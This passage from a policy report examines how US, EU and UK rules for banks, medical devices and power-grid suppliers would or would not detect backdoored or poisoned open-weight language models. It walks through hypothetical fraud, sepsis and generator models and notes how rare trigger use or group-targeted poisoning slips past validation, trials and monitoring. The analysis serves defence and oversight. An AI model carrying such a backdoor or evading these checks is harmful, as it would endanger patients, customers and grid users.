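Bank supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks' safety, can question a bank about its fraud model before the model screens any payments and for as long as it remains in use, whereas investigators usually arrive after a loss. In the United States, the main document on the subject is guidance issued on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The guidance, numbered SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC, replaced 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7.

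### The US guidance of April 2026

The agencies define model risk as the potential for financial harm associated with models, including harm from decisions based on their output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* attributes a model's inherent risk to factors such as its assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limitations. It does not mention tampering or a developer who wants the model to fail.

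The main safeguard is validation, which "evaluates whether models perform as expected". Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, although the agencies allow earlier use when there is an urgent business need. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations and might restrict its use.

The agencies acknowledge that a bank buying a model "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology". They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, but don't explain how it could if the vendor refuses to help. Under the firmer 2011 guidance, banks were expected to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed their products. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main changes.

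The new guidance also has less force than the 2011 guidance, which, according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated as if it were law. Failure to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that such failure "alone" will not. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds that a bank never asked for its vendor's training records would now have to show that the omission was itself unsafe or unlawful.

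The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers AI models other than generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies excluded these two because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

The bank's fraud model is hard to classify. It began as a language model, which is generative, but the vendor has trained it to return a risk score, as older statistical models do. The agencies do not define generative AI in the guidance, so the bank could reasonably argue either way. Even if the guidance leaves the model out, the agencies expect the bank to determine the controls through its own risk management, so the classification has limited effect.

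### The fraud model in validation

A bank that applies the guidance in full would carry out the three components of validation and monitoring that the agencies describe, along with "effective challenge", their term for critical review by independent experts.

| Step | What the bank sees | What the vendor may withhold | What could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The vendor's account of the design and data | Payment records, code and weights | A few hundred poisoned payments, or a backdoor in the base model |
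| Outcomes analysis | Its own scores and later reports of fraud | Other customers' results | A backdoor that nobody has used, or fraud that nobody reports |
| Ongoing monitoring | Changes in scores and losses | What changed in an update | A trigger that a thief uses sparingly |
| Effective challenge | Whatever the bank has collected | Anything the contract does not cover | Corruption that leaves evidence only outside the bank |

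To assess **conceptual soundness**, the bank's validators examine the main design choices, the selection of data and the developer's own tests. This step is good at finding unintentional flaws. For example, validators might learn that most of the vendor's million payments came from one country, so the model may misjudge payments from elsewhere. But 250 poisoned payments would not change the vendor's description of its data, and the vendor may know very little about the data used to train the base model.

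The agencies accept that, for some models, comparing the model with another may be more practical than examining the theory behind it. The bank could compare the new model with its old fraud system, but the payments used would probably not include any with a trigger.

This step is nevertheless the most likely of the four to expose malicious training, because it deals directly with the training data. If the vendor handed over its payment records, the validators could look for fraudulent payments labeled "legitimate". The guidance would support asking for the records, but the vendor could refuse.

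**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. The bank needs little from the vendor for this, since it has its own scores and its customers' fraud reports. General sabotage would show up as higher losses. An unused backdoor would not affect the results, and one in use might affect them only slightly. If the bank normally misses 3,000 fraudulent payments a year and a thief gets another 100 through, the total rises by about 3%, which ordinary changes in fraud could easily hide.

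The bank would have a better chance of finding a trigger if it looked for patterns among the fraudulent payments the model missed. An odd phrase in 100 of 3,100 reference fields would stand out, although a trigger made of ordinary words might not. This search would fit the agencies' guidance, which mentions outlier analysis as one form of outcomes analysis. The search works only if someone reports the fraud. Money launderers who move funds between their own companies will not complain to the bank, so a model that let their payments through could look accurate for years.

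In **ongoing monitoring**, the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Monitoring would probably catch a thief who pushed 5,000 payments through in one afternoon, but it might miss one who used the trigger twice a week. A vendor that hosts the model can also replace it overnight, and a corrupted version could score ordinary payments exactly as before. The bank would need a contractual right to notice of each update and would have to validate the new version.

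**Effective challenge** requires reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to change the outcome. Being independent of the staff who want to use the model gives reviewers no extra access to the vendor, but they can refuse to approve the purchase until the vendor names its base model and provides the weights for a backdoor scan. The agencies allow outside parties to validate vendor products, so the bank could hire specialists to do the scan. The guidance does not require a scan, and a reviewer who thinks of model risk as honest error may never ask for one.

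### Generative and agentic systems

When the agencies issued the guidance, they promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It is unclear whether they had done so by early December. In June, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

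On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to these systems. Following a recent executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary fraud detection as well as far more capable systems. The framework gives examiners subjects to raise, including a model's origin, but sets no requirements or expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may record a system's provenance in its inventory and consider it when classifying risk. Controls may cover the integrity of data and models, and monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An examiner could use any of these points to ask about backdoors, although the law firm's summary does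 not mention them.

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure increase, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A failure of the fraud model could have serious consequences because payments with low scores go through without human review. Human oversight is one of the framework's main controls, but a backdoor that lowers the scores of the thief's payments would keep them from reaching the bank's investigators.

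The bank could close part of this gap by sending investigators a random 1% of low-scoring payments. For a bank with ten million payments a year, that would add about 100,000 reviews. If a thief used the trigger 100 times, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of those payments, and an investigator would still have to recognise it as fraud.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

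Banks can also use guidance from two federal bodies that do not supervise them. Watson (2026) reports in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* that the Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in financial services in February 2026. It adapts a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and emphasizes accountability, transparency and resilience. NIST has since drafted a framework for testing and validating AI systems, and accepted comments on it until 6 October. A bank could use these documents to decide what to request from a vendor, but they do not require the vendor to provide it.

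### US rules on suppliers

Because the bank bought its model, guidance on third-party risk applies whether or not the model counts as generative. The current version, from 2023, is not binding. It lists points for banks to consider when negotiating a contract, such as the right to audit the supplier. In September 2026 the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed a shorter replacement, which is also not binding. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the agencies plan to withdraw the 2023 version once they finish the new one.

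The proposal would leave out such detailed lists. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the agencies recognise that a financial technology company may not allow visits to its premises or may be unable to share some of the information a bank requests. The bank could decide that other factors compensate. That may be sensible for many risks. For example, if a supplier has only a short trading history, a second supplier on standby would limit the disruption if the first one failed. Missing training records seem harder to compensate for. If the supplier promised to repay losses, the bank's money would be protected, but the bank still would not know whether the model has a backdoor.

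The proposed definition of a "higher-risk" relationship also fits this problem poorly. It covers relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or, where disruption is reasonably likely, material financial harm. A supplier outage is clearly a disruption, but a corrupted fraud model would keep running and scoring every payment, so a bank that plans mainly for outages could easily overlook it.

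The agencies could also help by recognising that banks can join a consortium to manage third-party risk together. Twenty banks that use the same vendor could share the cost of a thorough audit and would have more bargaining power than any one of them. They could also compare the frauds they missed. A thief who used the trigger only five times at each bank would leave 100 examples in their combined records.

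### Audit rights in the EU and the UK

The European Union gives banks firmer rights against suppliers through a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier and to copy relevant documents on site. The definition of such a function takes account of defective performance as well as disruption, so it suits a corrupted model better than the American proposal does. For technically complex services, the bank must also check that its auditors have the necessary skills.

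A European bank could use these rights to examine the vendor's data history, access logs and training code. But the act does not mention training data or model weights, so the bank would be wise to name them in the contract. Rules under the act extend audit rights to some subcontractors, but the developer of an open-weight base model is probably not a subcontractor. The EU's separate AI Act places some duties on model developers.

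European authorities also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. They can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on a supplier that does not cooperate. They choose suppliers largely for their importance to that system, so a small vendor of fraud-detection models would be unlikely to qualify.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has had principles for model risk in effect since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and they define a model broadly, with no exception for generative AI. Under the principles, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor has validated its model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data is relevant, and monitor the model's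 results using the bank's own outcomes. This puts more pressure on vendors to produce evidence than the new American guidance does, but validation would still miss a backdoor if the bank's standards covered only unintentional errors.

The authority separately expects banks to secure audit and information rights in contracts for important outsourced services. Under the UK's regime for critical third parties, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators can then require information directly from those suppliers. As in the EU, the regime would be more likely to cover a large cloud company than the bank's vendor.

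European supervisors' concerns in autumn 2026 went beyond the choice of supplier. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A bank that can quickly switch back to its old fraud system would limit its losses from a backdoor, even if it never learned who planted it.

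### Whether flexible supervision is enough

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. There is a reasonable case for this view. A rule that required a particular backdoor scanner could soon be obsolete, and examiners can change their questions much faster than agencies can change a rule. Such a rule might also lead banks to trust a clean result too much.

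Two people told Anand and colleagues that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. The questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank Service Company Act also lets the agencies examine many of the services a vendor performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself.

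McKenzie (2026) argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into. Under the proposed third-party guidance, a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities.

In September 2026, regulators said that core providers, which run banks' central record-keeping systems, sometimes offer banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A bank that struggles to get answers from a company it pays is unlikely to do better with the developer of a free model. If an examiner asks whether the fraud model has Chinese components, the bank may only be able to repeat what its vendor told it. Cursor's customers would have given the wrong answer before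 the company disclosed that it had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

Examiners also have less freedom than before to press banks on this issue. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and formal supervisory warnings (OCC, 2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the new standards direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop such limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

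The agencies' priorities are defensible for most model faults, because a serious fault will usually show up in the bank's results, and examiners can act on those. Malicious training is an exception. Until someone uses a backdoor, the only warning may be a gap in the vendor's records or the vendor's refusal to name the base model, and an examiner could easily classify either as a documentation concern. The American approach would work much better for this risk if the agencies stated that missing evidence about the origin of a high-consequence model can itself be a material risk.

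## Medical device review

Medical device regulators question the company that makes a model, whereas bank supervisors mostly question the bank that uses it. Device regulators can often keep a product off the market until they have seen enough evidence.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads patients' notes and test results and warns staff when someone may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like the bank's vendor, the company fine-tuned an open-weight language model. A backdoor in the model might keep the tool from warning staff about any patient whose notes contain a certain phrase. Poisoned training data might also make it miss sepsis in one group of patients.

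### What the maker must show in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, and the evidence it asks for depends on the device's risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices are reviewed through an easier route, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

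A 510(k) does not always need a clinical trial. The sepsis company might instead run its tool on old records of patients whose diagnoses are known and report how many cases it caught. That is a behavioural test, so it could miss a backdoor for the same reasons the bank's tests could.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device and includes an example of a model card. It lists data poisoning among the security threats to AI devices. But the draft is non-binding and marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA later put the final version on its B-list of guidance it plans to publish if resources allow.

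### Cybersecurity rules

The FDA's cybersecurity requirements have more force because Congress wrote the main ones into law. They apply to "cyber devices", broadly devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. As the trade magazine 24x7 explains, a maker must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide a software bill of materials. This inventory must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

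In early 2026, the FDA updated its advice on meeting these requirements. The recommendations are non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), but a maker that ignores them must satisfy the law another way. One of the main expectations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), is threat modelling, in which a maker works out who might attack the device, what they could reach and how. The FDA also recommends vulnerability and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and controls that let only authorised users change how the device works.

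These measures protect well against an intruder who tries to alter the sepsis model in a hospital. They protect much less if the model was already corrupt when the company finished training it. A penetration test checks for ways to break into the device, and the access controls would protect corrupt weights just as they would protect uncorrupted ones.

Threat modelling is more promising because the maker can include attacks on the training process. The sepsis company could list a poisoned dataset, a dishonest engineer and a compromised base model as threats, then show what it had done about each. An FDA reviewer could ask why a threat was missing. The software inventory might also name the base model, but as with AI bills of materials, naming the model does not show how it was trained.

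### Updates and bought-in models

A device maker can get the FDA's agreement in advance to certain changes to its AI software. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) explains how the maker's plan should describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the maker can then update the software without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers.

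The sepsis company might use such a plan to retrain its model every year on recent patients. This improves safety, since patients and medical practice change. But if an insider poisoned the third year's data, the corrupted model could pass every test in the plan and reach hospitals without another FDA review. The company could reduce this risk if the plan also required checks on the source and labels of new data.

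The FDA reviews the finished device, not the general-purpose model it is built on, and the device maker is responsible for the components it buys or downloads. The FDA can therefore hold one company accountable, but that company may know as little about its base model as the bank's vendor does.

### Clinical tools that escape review

Some clinical AI tools never reach the FDA's reviewers because US law does not count certain software that supports a health professional's decisions as a medical device. Among other conditions for this exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. The sepsis tool might not qualify for the exclusion, because staff could not easily check how a language model had reached its warning.

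Reviewing a model's reasons is a weaker safeguard if those reasons leave out what drove the answer. Wang and colleagues gave clinical models an age bias, and the models rarely mentioned age in their reasoning, so a doctor reading it might have found nothing to object to.

Tools for scheduling and billing also generally fall outside device review. So do general-purpose chatbots whose developers do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment, even if doctors use them that way. A hospital that relies on such a chatbot would have to do its own checks, and it may have no more access to the model than any other customer.

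### How the two European laws fit together

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body must assess the evidence before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate to inspect products, and makers pay them for the assessments.

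The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker still follows the device law's procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The maker can keep a single set of technical documents for both laws.

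Those requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the law online.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for developers of new general-purpose models |
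| 2 August 2027 | Developers of older general-purpose models must comply |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin to apply to medical devices |

If the sepsis company puts its tool on the market before August 2028, the high-risk requirements will generally apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have a separate deadline of August 2030.

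The requirements could also become narrower before they take effect. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply in full. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products listed there. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the revision of the device rules to become the main forum for settling how the laws fit together.

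Device makers have wanted a single set of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported in May that industrial AI had received an exemption but medical devices had not, against the industry body's wishes. The complaint about duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but the AI Act explicitly covers poisoned data and models, so a single set of device rules would need equivalent provisions to give the same protection.

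### Poisoning under Article 15

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). Model poisoning is particularly relevant to the sepsis company because its base model is a pre-trained component.

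The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That description covers a stranger who plants text on the web, but it may not cover an engineer with permission to edit the training data, and it clearly does not cover the company itself. The duty to address poisoning is not expressly limited to outsiders, so a notified body could ask how the company prevents its own staff from corrupting the data. However, if the company had planted a backdoor itself, it would also be in charge of the measures meant to find it.

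Article 10 also requires makers to manage the origin, collection and labelling of their data. Their technical documents must describe any pre-trained systems they used and how they modified them, and include dated test reports signed by the people responsible. Makers must keep these documents for ten years. If someone discovered a backdoor in the eighth year, investigators would at least know what the company had claimed and who had signed the tests.

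### What European inspectors can see

The AI Act gives inspectors, called notified bodies, unusually strong rights to evidence. A notified body must have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant to its task. It can require more tests, or run its own if the company's tests are unsatisfactory. It must also be allowed to visit the places where the company designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and it carries out periodic audits.

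Access to the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, is harder to obtain. The notified body must make a reasoned request, and it can do so only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. A backdoor scan would therefore not be a routine part of the assessment. A notified body could argue that queries and documents are insufficient from the start because they can never rule out a backdoor, but it is too early to know whether that argument would succeed.

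If the training data does not meet the requirements, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again. For the sepsis tool, this could remove poisoned examples that an insider had put in the company's own data. Retraining from the same base model would do much less to remove a backdoor already in that model.

After a device is sold, national market surveillance authorities can also demand the documents and data. They can obtain source code if they need it to assess compliance and their other checks have not been enough. For a language model, the source code would probably be the least useful of these, since any corruption is likely to be in the weights.

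The base model's training data is again the hardest evidence to obtain. The Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to giving the device maker the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how the requirement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

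Developers of general-purpose models must also describe their training data to companies that build on those models, including the data's type, provenance and curation. This would help the sepsis company, but a description provides much less information than the data itself. Many open-source models are exempt even from this requirement, unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk.

If an authority investigating the sepsis tool cannot get the information it needs about the base model, it can also ask the European Commission's AI Office to enforce access. The office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. This power is valuable because hospitals and device makers have no equivalent, but the authority can use it only once its investigation has stalled.

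### An experiment with poisoned medical text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tests how little false information it takes to corrupt a medical model. The paper simulates an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written with AI. An attacker could hide such articles in the invisible code of a web page, where people would not see them but a program collecting text might.

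According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team worked, replacing or corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Standard open-source medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. These benchmarks test general medical knowledge, and a model can do well on them while giving dangerous answers about a few subjects.

The team also developed a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a structured collection of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A hospital could use the check on a model that a vendor hosts, because it doesn't require finding the poison or inspecting the weights. It would be much less useful for the sepsis tool, because a missing warning contains no false statement to check.

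Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other clinicians, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The percentage is also hard to apply to larger models. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 110 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues later needed for their gibberish backdoor. Teaching a model false medicine may require more text than that backdoor did, because accurate articles on the same subject can counteract the false ones.

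Later work has extended the concern to fine-tuning, which the sepsis company controls. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used real patient data to test poisoned fine-tuning data and malicious instructions in prompts on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Both open-source and proprietary models were vulnerable. The poisoned data did not markedly degrade the models' general performance, so a regulator could not rely on an overall score to reveal the poisoning.

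### What a clinical trial can miss

A clinical trial measures how a device performs on average in the patients and conditions its maker expects. This is the right way to find out whether a sepsis tool helps, but a targeted harm can have little effect on the average.

Suppose the company runs a trial with 2,000 sepsis patients and the tool should catch 90% of them. A poisoned dataset has cut that rate to 45% for a group that makes up 1% of patients.

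| Patients | Number in the trial | Cases caught without poisoning | Cases caught with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 1,980 | 1,782 | 1,782 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 1,791 (89.55%) |

The overall result would fall by less than half a percentage point, which nobody would notice because the trial's margin of error is about 1.3 points either way. The harm would be obvious in separate results for the targeted group, where the tool would miss 11 of 20 patients instead of the normal two. But a trial usually reports results for groups chosen in advance, such as men and women or different age ranges. An attacker could choose a less familiar group, such as patients who take an uncommon drug.

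A trigger phrase would be harder still to find, because even a much larger trial would probably not include it.

Regulators could close some of this gap by running paired tests, like the bank's, on cases the maker has never seen. A notified body already has the power to run its own tests and could vary the drug, the hospital's name or the patient's nationality in a few hundred sepsis records.

### Reports of harm after sale

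Once hospitals use a device, regulators can learn from far more patients than any trial includes. In the United States, makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

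The EU's device law generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. From August 2028, the AI Act will require a separate report for medical devices only if an incident breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights. The maker of the sepsis tool might have to file this report if the tool unlawfully discriminated against a group of patients.

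Reporting could expose the poisoned sepsis tool even if staff reported only a small share of its mistakes. Suppose 200 hospitals use it on a total of 100,000 sepsis patients a year. It would miss about 10,450 of them, compared with 10,000 without the poisoning. Each hospital would have only two or three extra missed cases a year, too few to notice. If staff reported one miss in 20, regulators would receive about 520 reports. About 28 would concern the targeted group, compared with about five expected from its share of patients.

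That calculation is optimistic. Regulators would see the pattern only if the reports recorded the characteristic that the targeted patients shared and if staff recognised the missing warning as a possible device failure. Sepsis kills many patients whose doctors do everything right, and a doctor who notices the infection late may blame the disease or their own judgement.

The number of missed cases might not rise over time either. If the tool was corrupt when it went on the market, there would be no earlier period when it worked properly to compare against. A hospital could address this by running its previous sepsis alert alongside the new tool and having staff review the patients that only the old alert flagged.

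Investigators would also need the exact notes and test results that the model processed, and a copy of the model version used. The AI Act requires makers and hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Six months may be too short for a rarely used backdoor, and the logs need not contain a patient's full notes. Hospitals would do better to keep the inputs for longer, subject to privacy law.

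Under European device law, after a serious incident, the manufacturer must tell the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Without that rule, the sepsis company could respond to a patient's death by retraining the model, and might destroy important evidence by overwriting the only copy that still contained the backdoor.

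## Supplier checks in critical infrastructure

Unlike medical devices, most software for power stations and water plants needs no regulator's approval before sale. Operators of power, water and telecoms networks largely have to judge suppliers themselves, including suppliers they do not fully trust.

Suppose a power company buys a model that reads sensor data and maintenance notes to warn staff 30 days before a generator is likely to fail. The vendor built it on an open-weight language model. A backdoor could stop the warnings for any generator whose notes contain a certain phrase, and an attacker could use it to let a large generator fail during a cold spell.

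### The North American grid standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, requires grid companies to have a written plan for managing supplier risks to their high- and medium-impact control systems and to the equipment that guards access to those systems (Rosemond, *Supply Chain Risk Management*, 2025).

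The plan must cover how the company assesses the risks of a purchase, how vendors report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company controls vendors' remote access, and how it verifies that software is authentic and unaltered. Like any signature check, this last step would catch tampering with the generator model only if the tampering happened after the vendor signed the file. The standard contains nothing specific to AI models or training data.

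The standard may not cover the generator model. It generally covers only systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and a forecast made 30 days ahead probably could not. It also excludes the actual terms of contracts, so a company that asks about the base model and gets no answer can still comply.

Supplier checks have been weaker in practice than the plans suggest. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013* gives secondhand accounts of several companies that sent security questionnaires to suppliers and then ignored the answers, or noted unsatisfactory ones without following up. In September 2025, FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) gave NERC until March 2027 to submit new or modified standards that close gaps in supply-chain risk management. The standards must address how companies identify and respond to these risks, and how the rules apply to "protected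 cyber assets", which are other devices on the same network as critical systems (ReliabilityFirst's *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2025)).

In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 security standards from an older project. NERC completed the final draft of *CIP-013-3* (2024), the next version of the supply-chain standard, more than a year before the September order, so it was not a response to that order.

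### Guidance on AI in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is non-binding guidance on using AI in operational technology, meaning systems that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber agency and partners that include the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

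The agencies advise operators to have vendors explain how AI is built into a product, provide a software bill of materials and clarify the supply chain of the AI models. Their example of a supply-chain detail is where the vendor hosts a model, from which an operator can learn little about how the model was trained. They also warn that foreign suppliers may have to obey government directions that conflict with the customer's interests. A vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice, but customers would learn of a backdoor this way only if an honest vendor discovered it.

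The generator model resembles a fictional case in the guidance about a company considering AI to predict generator failures. The main risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The requirements cover access to data, reliable predictions, data protection, network capacity and false alarms, but not who trained the model or on what. A company that copied this assessment would be prepared for inaccurate predictions but not for a model trained with malicious intent.

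The agencies' advice to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings, is more useful against a backdoor. An engineer who measured unusual vibration could discover that the model had missed a failing generator, whatever the reason for the miss. The agencies also recommend failsafes and limits on what AI can control without a human. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

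### Two European laws

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires operators in energy, water, transport, telecoms and other sectors to manage the security of their supply chains. They must consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities, product quality and development procedures. A European power company could use this duty to justify asking its vendor for training records. But the developer of a downloaded base model is probably not a direct supplier.

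NIS2 also allows European authorities to jointly assess critical supply chains, and operators must take the results into account. These assessments can include non-technical risks. The directive's preamble mentions undue influence by a foreign state and concealed backdoors, so the authorities could consider a model's country of origin even if no test had found a problem with the model.

The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, requires makers of hardware and software to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that these do not compromise the product's security. Makers must also draw up a software bill of materials, although they need not give it to customers. The generator model's vendor would struggle to argue that a free base model needed no due diligence. But lawmakers wrote the act with ordinary software in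 mind, and it is unclear what diligence would be enough for billions of weights that nobody can read as they would source code.

| Rule | What it requires or advises about origin | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-013 | Grid companies verify that software came unaltered from the vendor | A backdoor added before the vendor released the model |
| CISA's guidance | Operators ask about the supply chain of AI models | An incomplete or false answer |
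| NIS2 | Operators assess the security practices of direct suppliers | Corruption by the base model's developer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers exercise due diligence over third-party components | A backdoor that reasonable checks miss |

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

British experts have checked a distrusted supplier much more closely than any of these rules require. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff examined the equipment that Huawei sold to British telecoms operators and had access to the source code.

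Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the work. Staff needed the same security clearance as officials with frequent, uncontrolled access to classified information. From 2014 an oversight board reported each year to the National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

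The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But in its *Annual Report 2018*, the board could offer only "limited assurance".

One reason was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only a subset of the source code, so the experts had been reviewing incomplete code. Huawei sent the code again, finishing three months early, and every new package contained more code than the old one.

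The other problem took much longer to fix. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the version that a machine runs. The experts in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. To confirm that the two matched, the experts had to compile the code themselves and get an equivalent binary. They could not, because Huawei's own process did not reliably produce the same binary twice.

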